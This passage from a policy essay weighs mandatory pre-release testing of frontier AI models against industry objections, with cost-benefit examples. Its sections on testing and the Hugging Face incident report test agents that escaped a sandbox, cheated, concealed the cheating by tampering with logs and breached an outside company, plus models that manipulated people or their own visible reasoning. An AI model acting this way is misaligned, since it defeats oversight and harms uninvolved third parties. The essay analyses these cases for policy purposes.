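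Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making the company one of its assessors. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition.

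Companies and safety officials reply, reasonably, that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to test its models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that most expertise in frontier safety is still inside the companies. A rule against hiring anyone with ties to these companies would leave evaluators with fewer people who know where to look for problems. Requiring public disclosure and a waiting period before someone assesses a former employer would preserve more of that expertise. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover disclosure and cooling-off periods.

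Some critics suspect a bias in the other direction, with evaluators too ready to find danger. Several evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI catastrophes. The need for access pushes evaluators towards milder conclusions, but nobody has measured either effect, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Publishing methods and data helps with both because readers can then check the results without having to trust the evaluator.

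*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone at the campaign group ControlAI, makes the more radical objection that evaluation organizations are not really independent and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from the companies. If nobody finds a danger, a company can release its model without having shown that it is safe. This fairly describes the effect of some evaluations, but it is a weaker criticism of METR's October review, which said that Anthropic had not provided enough evidence to rule out misalignment.

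The larger problem may be that AI evaluation is not a settled profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders check AI developers less rigorously than they check company accounts, consumer products or food supplies. An accountant who finds a problem can point to professional standards and fall back on other clients, while an AI evaluator may have only a handful of developers to evaluate, all of which talk to one another.

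### Developers with less published testing

The companies that gave METR access are among the easiest to study. By early 2025, METR had also listed safety policies from Amazon, G42, Microsoft and xAI, but none of these four companies appears in its Frontier Risk Report. Because a company could withdraw without public notice, readers can't tell whether any of them initially took part.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compares developers' published practices in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. It credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits. It finds that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

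The index also notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. Without a threshold, a company can run a careful test and decide afterwards what result would have been worrying.

Outside the frontier companies, tests may be private because no suitable public ones exist. Cisco told Axios that it had built an internal benchmark for its new open-source security models because it had no better way to measure them. Outsiders can't check whether the benchmark is good unless Cisco publishes it. Businesses that buy AI systems have a similar problem. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often a model writes insecure code or how much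 its answers vary with the prompt.

A company that publishes little about its testing may still do excellent testing and keep it secret to protect its methods. But customers and governments can't distinguish that company from one that hardly tests at all, so it has less reason to pay for good testing.

### Why tests get shorter

Delaying a model's release for more testing is expensive. If a new model would bring in $20 million a day more than the one it replaces, four extra weeks of testing would postpone $560 million in revenue. The company would recover some of that later if the model stayed on sale for longer, but developers soon replace their models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a four-week delay would have taken up more than a third of that period.

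The benefit of the extra weeks of testing is much harder to put in a budget. The evaluators might find nothing, and if they missed a serious danger, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model. Even a careful, honest manager who counts only the company's money will therefore tend to choose less testing than the public would want.

Competition makes it harder for a company to choose longer testing. If two companies are about to release similar models and one spends four more weeks on tests, the other can sign up its customers in the meantime. Both might be happy to wait if they knew the other would too. A White House official told Curi that companies worried about the danger have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models." That is true of each company, but one that slows down alone takes the whole loss of business and may barely affect how soon dangerous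 models arrive.

Developers don't always give in to these pressures. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and restricted Astra's internal use before it had finished testing, because an early result was alarming enough to justify these steps. A delay is much harder to justify when the early tests look fine, even though a more thorough test might then find something they missed.

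Computing power also limits testing, because outside testers compete for it with paying customers and the developer's next training run. This may be one reason testers end up sharing a connection. Material for harder tests can also be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark of serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 could cost up to $2 million. EquiStamp would also have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

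### Releasing early and repairing later

Software companies often release a product before it is finished, watch what goes wrong and send out fixes. They have good reason to, because users do things that no tester would think of.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100,000 requests of some kind. A laboratory test with 30,000 independent trials has about a 26% chance of producing at least one such answer. A service that receives a million of these requests a day will produce about ten on the first day. A developer who monitors the service closely learns more from a day of real use than from weeks of laboratory testing.

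Laboratory tests can also measure the wrong thing. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among others, argues that common benchmarks are a doubtful guide to how systems perform in real use. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) make a similar case about short tests and call for evaluation that continues after a system is in use. These are good arguments for monitoring a model after release, but they don't show that a developer should test it less beforehand. A developer that shortened its tests without improving its monitoring would know less about the model before release and no more afterward.

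Fixing problems after release works best when mistakes are visible, limited and reversible. If a chatbot gives bad advice about spreadsheets, users complain, the harm is small, and the company can change the model on its own servers for everyone at once. A staged release extends this approach to somewhat riskier models. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for the most advanced cyber work, so it could learn from real use before many people had access.

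Finding and fixing faults after release works badly for the dangers that safety frameworks cover. Someone who has obtained instructions for a biological weapon keeps them after the developer fixes the filter, and has no reason to report the fault. A model that hides its misbehavior may produce no complaints. Some harm can also occur before a model is released, as it did in the Hugging Face breach.

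The argument for fixing a model after release is weakest for *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people delete the old one. Users can also remove the model's refusals by training it further, so evaluators need to test what it can do after deliberate modification as well as how it ordinarily behaves. OpenAI took outside advice on this problem for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. METR reviewed the methods of OpenAI's risk experiments, made recommendations and later published an account of how OpenAI had responded to them.

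Outsiders can study a released open-weight model more deeply than almost any closed one, because they have access to its internal workings, can run it for as long as they can pay for the computing, and don't need to stay on good terms with the developer. They may well find a danger that the developer missed, but by then thousands of people may already have copies of the model.

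## The case for requiring tests before release

The simplest reason to require tests before release, instead of leaving them to each developer, is that discovering a model's dangers does little good once thousands of people have downloaded it. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, the psychologist Gary Marcus recalls asking the US Senate in 2023 for "preflight" tests of widely used models. The tests would ideally be mandatory and independent, and might follow the way the government weighs a new drug's benefits and risks. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now supports the idea.

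More people took up the case for required testing before release in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Representative Greg Casar called for regular, mandatory and independent safety testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) cites the incident as proof that frontier systems need better testing. Senator Maria Cantwell pressed for a strong federal testing apparatus at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing.

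Two people who work more directly on AI want something slightly different from required tests before release. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes turning companies' own frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. A company could fail such a bar long before it had a model to release. METR's president, Chris Painter (2026), told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He called for more public disclosure of models' capabilities and of incidents, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. His evidence supports the case for required tests, but Congress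 could grant his request for disclosure without requiring tests.

The case depends on four claims:

1. A released model can do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Careful tests before release can reveal a useful share of the dangers.
3. Developers left alone will test too little.
4. The harm that testing avoids is greater than the cost of waiting.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer can often undo a release. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls and then restored them, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic could do this because it controls access to the models, but no company could do the same with an open-weight model.

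Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, though. If it helps someone steal a million medical records, the patients can't change their medical histories the way they could change stolen passwords.

The possibility of permanent harm is a reason to wait before releasing a model. A company can still release a model after 20 days of testing, but it can't take back weights it has already published. However, delay can do permanent damage too. If a new model would have found a flaw in a hospital's network before criminals exploited that flaw to steal records, releasing the model a month later won't get the records back.

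So the claim is true, but it covers only some releases and some dangers, chiefly open-weight models and help with biological weapons.

### What tests can catch

Tests have caught serious problems in time, as they did with GPT-5.5's safeguards and an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. METR published its findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on June 26, 2026. About two weeks later, Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems while cheating on a test. Nobody could have predicted the break-in from METR's result, but METR had correctly identified Sol's tendency to cheat.

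Tests for hidden misbehavior are getting less reliable. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning, partly because models have become better at manipulating it and can do more without it. At the September hearing, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. He answered, "Minus 12 months" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

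Even supporters of a testing requirement accept that tests can't prove a model safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favor of mandatory verification, concedes that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. But the case for requiring tests depends only on their having a decent chance of finding a danger that would otherwise reach the public.

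For a test to prevent a disaster, the model must be dangerous, the test must reveal the danger, and the developer must respond with something that works and that it would not have done anyway. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, a 40% chance that the test reveals the danger if so, and a 50% chance that the developer then responds in this way. The chance that the test prevents the disaster is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 1%.

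The last of these chances may be the easiest to improve. The Belfer Center's researchers found a proportionate public response to only 14% of the significant findings they examined. If developers really acted on only 14% of findings, the 1% would fall to 0.28%. If they always acted effectively, it would rise to 2%, even with no better tests. A law that required testing but let companies ignore the results could therefore achieve very little.

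### Why a developer might skip a worthwhile test

Suppose a company can spend 20 days testing a new model before release. Each day of delay costs it $5 million, so the test costs $100 million. The test has a 1% chance of preventing a $50 billion loss, which makes it worth $500 million on average.

Most of that loss would fall on other people. If the company would bear a tenth of it, the test is worth only $50 million to the company, which does better by skipping it. At that share, the company would choose the test if delay cost it less than $2.5 million a day. It would also choose the test if it had to bear more than a fifth of the loss, which is why some people would rather change liability rules than require tests.

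Companies sometimes accept a delay, as OpenAI did in August 2026, but people inside the industry doubt that companies can keep doing this alone. Nolan reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories know the competitive pressure well, so their statement is fairly good evidence that developers left alone will test too little. The evidence is weaker because some of them stand to gain from rules that also bind their rivals.

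Other industries don't let a company decide alone whether its product is ready for release. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a new plane is ready to fly, and that drug companies don't have the final say on their own trials. The comparison works well for incentives but less well for the tests themselves, because engineers know much more about what makes a wing fail than evaluators know about what makes a model deceive someone.

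### Whether the wait is worth it

For society, the relevant cost of delay is the cost to everyone, which may be more or less than the $5 million a day the company loses. If customers buy a rival's model in the meantime, the rival gains much of that money. But if the new model would have been worth far more to users than its price, they lose that extra value, which the company's accounts don't include.

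The test is worth $500 million and takes 20 days, so society gains from it only if each day of delay costs society less than $25 million. The net gain is $300 million if a day of delay costs $10 million, but at $40 million a day the test leaves society $300 million worse off.

The answer changes easily. In this table, each row after the first changes one number and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Average harm avoided | Society gains if delay costs everyone less than | Does the company test by choice? |
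|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $25 million a day | No: $50 million saved, $100 million spent |
| Chance of preventing the loss is 0.1% | $50 million | $2.5 million a day | No: $5 million saved, $100 million spent |
| Chance of preventing the loss is 5% | $2.5 billion | $125 million a day | Yes: $250 million saved, $100 million spent |
| Test takes 60 days | $500 million | $8.3 million a day | No: $50 million saved, $300 million spent |
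| Company bears 30% of the loss | $500 million | $25 million a day | Yes: $150 million saved, $100 million spent |

Requiring a test before release helps only if the test is worth doing and the company would otherwise skip it. If the test has a 5% chance of preventing the loss, the company will run it anyway. If the chance is 0.1%, the requirement probably does more harm than good, unless rivals gain most of what the company loses by testing.

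The length of the test also matters. Suppose the first five days give a 0.5% chance of preventing the loss and the other 15 days add another 0.5%. If delay costs society $20 million a day, the full test leaves society $100 million better off than no test, but stopping after five days leaves it $150 million better off. A rule requiring 20 days for every model would waste $50 million in this case.

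Delay can also be dangerous. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defenses against other AI systems, and that there is only a narrow window in which to secure critical systems. If the 20-day wait had a 0.5% chance of letting through a $50 billion attack that the new model would have stopped, the expected loss would cancel half the benefit of the test and lower the limit from $25 million to $12.5 million a day. A developer can reduce this risk by giving trusted defenders early access while the tests continue.

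Nobody has measured these numbers well. A disaster that a test prevented leaves no record, and disasters of this size are too rare to count how many the tests missed. A company can estimate its own lost sales but not what everyone else loses by waiting. The share of the damage it would pay for depends on how courts rule, and they have barely begun to consider the question. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Liu to expect a lot of confusing case law.

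Someone who puts the chance of preventing the loss at 5% will therefore accept 50 times as much delay as someone who puts it at 0.1%, and no existing evidence can show which of them is closer. The calculation still helps show where they disagree, but it can't prove that tests should be mandatory, because anyone can get the answer they want by choosing a small enough or large enough chance of disaster.

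### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents to evaluate its models' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. Some used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems.

Liu reports Painter's account that about 1,200 of the agents joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter told senators that the break-in, which early reports described as an attempt to steal the test answers, grew out of something more ambitious. The agents had developed ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs.

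Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the attackers took between July 9 and July 13, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

Hundreds of agents cooperated to attack a real company, which is strong evidence that frontier models need careful testing. It is much better to learn that they can do this before millions of people have access to the models. But the test also caused the harm. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part.

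Other tests have gone wrong too. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield note that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody noticed at the time. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security think tank IST, describes a Claude agent that tried to manipulate people during hacking tests that AISI had permitted. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

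A fair comparison of costs has to include the risk that the test itself causes a disaster. If the 20-day test had a 0.2% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 million, a fifth of the test's benefit. Requiring more tests without requiring better containment could increase the total danger.

Careful testing also requires knowing when to stop a test. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorized message board. Senator Josh Hawley called the decision to keep testing after such warnings reckless. A legal requirement could set conditions for halting a test as well as a release.

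METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune (2026) concludes that a regulator should be able to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. That is a good argument for investigative powers, but a government could create them without requiring tests before release.

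### Whether a check at release comes too late

A rule that applied only at release would probably not have prevented the break-in. METR had already finished its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other model involved, which OpenAI held mainly responsible, was a research prototype the company never intended to release, so a release check would not have covered it.

This was not the first sign of trouble inside OpenAI. In a letter to the company, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

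Hobbhahn asked Congress to consider requiring embedded evaluations throughout development, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. His organization objects to checks just before public release because by then a company may have been using the model for months to write code and run experiments. This matters more as AI does more of the work. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, notes that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

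In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) expects the danger inside companies to grow. He sees about a 50% chance that AI systems will be doing the whole research process by the end of 2028, and warns that companies would then have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. METR made the point about timing well before that attack, in a January 2025 note that rejects pre-deployment testing as an adequate framework for managing AI risk (*Updates*).

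The objection holds for a company's own agents, but much less for misuse by the public. Someone who wants a model's help to make a weapon normally can't get it until the company releases the model, so just before release is a sensible time to test. A rule tied to release is also easier to enforce because release has a clear date. A company may train and use dozens of versions during development, and a law covering that period would have to specify which ones need a test. Pachocki's safety bars for continued development would have the same problem.

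Earlier testing could also be cheaper. If 15 of the 20 days of testing took place while the company was still working on the model, testing would delay the launch by only five days and cost the company $25 million. The test is worth $50 million to the company, so it would have reason to test even without a law. The saving would be smaller if the model changed so much afterward that evaluators had to start again.

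Other critics think testing a model before release is not enough because it comes too early. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, argued in May that government oversight should cover all of development and use instead of relying on a single laboratory test of "frontier" models. It cited CAISI's own view that monitoring models after release is crucial. These objections are compatible with requiring a test before release, but they count against a law that treats the test as sufficient.

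### Who has to prove what

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction oppose evaluation regimes altogether. In their view, a company building something that experts think might kill everyone should have to prove that it won't, instead of carrying on until someone else finds a danger. They also think that evaluators lend companies credibility, because the public hears that independent experts have tested a model and assumes it is safe.

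The earlier example shows how misleading that assumption can be. The model had a 5% chance of being dangerous before the test, and the test would catch 40% of dangerous models. If the test never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 3.1%, since 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.95) ≈ 0.031. A headline saying only that the model had "passed" would omit both this remaining risk and the test's detection rate. To bring the risk down to 1%, the test would have to catch about 81% of dangerous models.

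Defenders of evaluation reply that the public already bears the burden of proof, because companies can generally sell whatever the law doesn't forbid. They see evaluators' work as a step toward stricter rules, since lawmakers can more easily require a test that already exists. Drug regulation in the United States developed in a similar way. The country began requiring companies to prove that new drugs work, as well as that they are safe, in 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster.

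Hobbhahn has asked Congress to require evaluations by law, which weakens another of the critics' complaints, that evaluators take attention away from legislation. The worry about credibility is stronger, although evaluators can reduce it by stating plainly what they failed to establish, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's August risk report.

Requiring companies to prove safety would be much stricter than requiring them to run tests. If a law allowed at most a 1% chance of danger, the company in the example would have to withhold its model even after a clean result, and it might never find a test good enough to allow release. For the most capable models, the law could amount to a ban. Some of the critics would welcome that, but people who support required tests because they expect a 20-day delay would be agreeing to something very different.

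## The arguments of those who resist

Very few people in the AI industry argue against testing models. Those who resist the proposals in Washington mostly object to being legally required to test models or to get approval before releasing them.

### Who opposes what

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He objects most strongly to requiring government approval before a model's release. In March 2026 he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would go to Washington before releasing a model, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site. In August he called the idea "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

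In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed a joint slowdown in frontier development. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an approval process or an exemption from antitrust law (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also thinks safety is up to the developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). This view leaves little room for a legal duty to test, but it allows any amount of voluntary testing.

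Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm often called a16z, objects to regulation more broadly. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, its founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), the firm argues that legal uncertainty hurts startups most because they can't afford to analyze every case separately. Since the 2026 filing concerns antitrust guidance and the founders' complaint is about rules that protect large companies, both are better evidence that a16z distrusts regulation than that it opposes testing.

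Meta set out its position in *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers to help use them. Meta is also giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. But Zuckerberg opposes "a rigid process and review timeline" for every model, and warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. He therefore accepts that a model should meet conditions before release, but wants companies to set them.

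In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, a16z and 19 other organizations signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They oppose banning open-weight models or placing "premature restrictions" on them, but they don't oppose tests. They argue that openness makes AI safer partly because it allows "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" by many outsiders. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, also reads the letter as an argument against banning or limiting open models. The signatories' preference for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" does hint at a disagreement over how tests should be used, because a government that followed this strictly could not hold back a model because of a test result alone.

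Google and OpenAI joined the letter's signatories within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google DeepMind and Microsoft also have testing agreements with CAISI, so a company can sign the letter and still let outsiders test its unreleased models.

Industry associations have taken similar positions. The American Innovators Network, a startup group, and the Linux Foundation signed the letter. The Frontier Model Forum advises using outside assessments "where appropriate", which amounts to support for voluntary testing.

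### OpenAI's change of position

In early June 2026, Sam Altman was in Washington asking Congress not to require approval before AI models are released. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on people familiar with his message, reports that he wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release.

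By September, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, gave the prospect of AI speeding up its own development as a reason to go beyond voluntary commitments. Six days later, he backed parts of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had supported such a federal mandate.

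OpenAI's position has changed less since June than it seems. The blueprint for federal law that it published that same week in June already included third-party audits, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026). Altman was resisting government approval, not outside checks. In September, OpenAI made its call for legislation more urgent, backed a particular bill and asked for what The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* calls "pre-deployment evaluation gates".

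A gate might only require a company to finish its evaluation before launch, or it might require an official to accept the result. OpenAI can support the first kind without contradicting what Altman said in June.

Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, consulted large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while drafting it. He says the industry refused to accept third-party audits, and the final bill left them out, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. OpenAI, however, now describes independent audits as a core element of good state laws.

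The heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and OpenAI (Sam Altman) all said in the summer of 2026 that outsiders should test frontier models before public release. They disagree about who should have final authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from its first day. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body that would start with voluntary reviews, and Altman proposes an international forum led by the United States. Many who resist new rules are therefore arguing against the largest developers.

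### What delay withholds

Zuckerberg believes the benefits of spreading AI widely outweigh the risks "by quite a margin", according to Quartz (2026). If a model can help scientists find drugs or engineers repair software, people lose something every day they wait for it. Delaying release for testing causes this loss with every model, but the testing only sometimes prevents harm.

As the earlier cost comparison showed, this can count for or against a test, depending on the numbers. Zuckerberg also suggests reducing the delay by giving the government saved copies of a model during training, so that its engineers can use them to find and repair software flaws before anyone else has the finished version. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, presents this favorably as an alternative to a federal review lasting up to a month.

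OpenAI's experience with Astra partly supports early testing, since the first warning came from an unfinished model. But Astra later had to repeat its browser attack on the browser's official release. Early testing can shorten the final check but can't replace it, because an early result may need checking again under realistic conditions.

The plan works best for software flaws, because engineers can patch them. If government scientists found that an unfinished model could help someone make a virus, there would be nothing comparable to patch. Zuckerberg suggests controlling physical materials, speeding up the development of treatments and changing course if harmful cases appear. He points out that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades and have rarely done so. That is reassuring only if the reason is that few people wanted to. If many wanted to but lacked the skill,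 a model that supplies it would remove the obstacle, and the first harmful case could be a catastrophe.

Delays from testing also add up less than people might expect. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 75 days, and evaluators spend 30 days on each one while the company works on the next. The first model reaches the public 30 days late, and so does the tenth. Users are always a month behind, which is a real drawback, but the delay doesn't grow to 300 days after ten models. It would grow only if testing also slowed work on later models, for instance by taking away staff or revenue.

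### Rivals in China

Sacks warns that an approval agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", whose developers would not face the same limits. Zuckerberg argues that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable because companies copy one another's advances within months. A 30-day wait would use up half of such a lead. An American agency also can't make a Chinese company wait before publishing a model that Americans can download.

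However, a company can keep using a model while evaluators test it. Its researchers can use it to build the next one, and the government can use it to protect important systems. Delaying the release would reduce the United States' lead in publicly available models, but its developers wouldn't necessarily lose their technical lead. If foreign companies learn partly by studying released models, the delay would also slow their copying.

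Kahn replies to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling data and identifying AI-generated content. Those rules show that China is willing to regulate AI, but they are a weak answer to Sacks because a labeling rule doesn't delay a model the way a month of safety tests would. Kahn's suggestion of exempting models built specifically for national security is more relevant, though he thinks the exemption is probably a bad idea.

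A group of senators blames unpredictable policy for the risk of losing customers to China. In a letter published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), they warn that without consistent rules for American models, businesses would have a reason to switch to foreign ones. Some evidence suggests that unpredictability worries customers. After Washington temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the British government began assessing what it would cost to lose American models, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites. Customers can plan for a 20-day test much more easily than for a sudden loss of access.

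Zuckerberg concedes that spending more time on new risks may be safer if American companies get more than a few months ahead. So the argument is fairly strong against a long or open-ended review while the lead is small, but much weaker against a short test with a deadline. Nobody has measured how many customers would leave over a delay of a few weeks, and Zuckerberg offers no estimate.

### Who can afford an audit

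A small company may have to pay about as much as a large one for the same audit. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects that "audits are fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot."

Suppose the law requires the same annual audit of every company, at a cost of $2 million. A company with yearly revenue of $10 million would spend 20% of it on the audit, which could easily put it out of business, while a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02%.

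Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would need an annual audit only if it had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and, over the previous 36 months, had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The company with $10 million a year would have taken in only $30 million over 36 months, so it would not have to pay for an audit.

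An audit would most burden a company just above the limits. Its revenue could be as low as about $17 million a year, so a $2 million audit would take 12% of it. But the company would also be spending an average of at least $333 million a year on AI development, and the audit would add only 0.6% to that. Investors who can pay for the development can probably pay for the audit. A $20 million audit, though, would add 6% and exceed the company's entire revenue.

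The company with $10 billion in revenue would also need continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, which would be required of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. If that assessment cost another $20 million a year, the company would pay $22 million in total, or 0.22% of its revenue. That is eleven times what the company just above the lower limits would pay, but a much smaller share of revenue.

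The exemption is only partial. Any company that trains a model above the computing limit would have to publish a report when releasing it, whatever its revenue. A startup that adapts a very large downloaded model might have to publish one too, because the bill counts computing from the original training run as well as later modifications. That would depend on how regulators and courts read the definition. Writing a report costs much less than an audit, but a startup would still want to know whether the rule applied to it.

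The standard they have to meet may matter more to open-weight developers than the fee. A law requiring safeguards that still work after users modify a model might prevent them from releasing any highly capable open-weight model. The July letter acknowledges that developers lose control of the weights after publishing them, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Zuckerberg adds that Hugging Face used open models to repair flaws after the July break-in. That is decent evidence that open models are valuable, but an open model that had gone through a month of testing would have been just as useful.

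### Rules that large companies help write

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the officials or rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Andreessen and Horowitz describe the general pattern as successful companies climbing up and then pulling "the rope ladder up behind them".

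This could happen in AI without anyone acting dishonestly. A new agency would need experts, and most of them work for large developers or for evaluators who depend on those developers for access. They would naturally recommend the procedures they already use. If those procedures included an eight-week laboratory trial and a large safety department, a new competitor would have to pay for both before it could sell anything, even if a cheaper method worked just as well.

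The Patriot Post's column compares this to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and admitted no new major carrier in 40 years. The columnist says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the piece, so its factual claims need checking, but the comparison is useful. An agency with the power to withhold approval could keep out a new AI company, as the board could keep out a new airline, but an auditor who publishes a report can't. Capture is therefore a much better argument against release approval than against required audits. The argument is also particularly strong against Hassabis's proposal, because the largest companies would probably provide much of an industry-funded body's money.

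The column also claims that an approval process based on model size would favor Anthropic over startups. But most startups would fall below the size limit and need no approval. Amodei similarly points out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. A well-funded challenger about to cross the limit would have more reason to complain.

Even without a law, large developers have considerable power because they write their own safety frameworks. People who worry that large companies would control a public standard should also worry about the private standards those companies already control.

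Sacks's antitrust argument is stronger. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to release models more slowly, customers would have fewer choices and might pay more, whatever the companies' motives. But a law could require each company to test its models without letting rivals agree on how fast to work.

### Whether the science can carry legal weight

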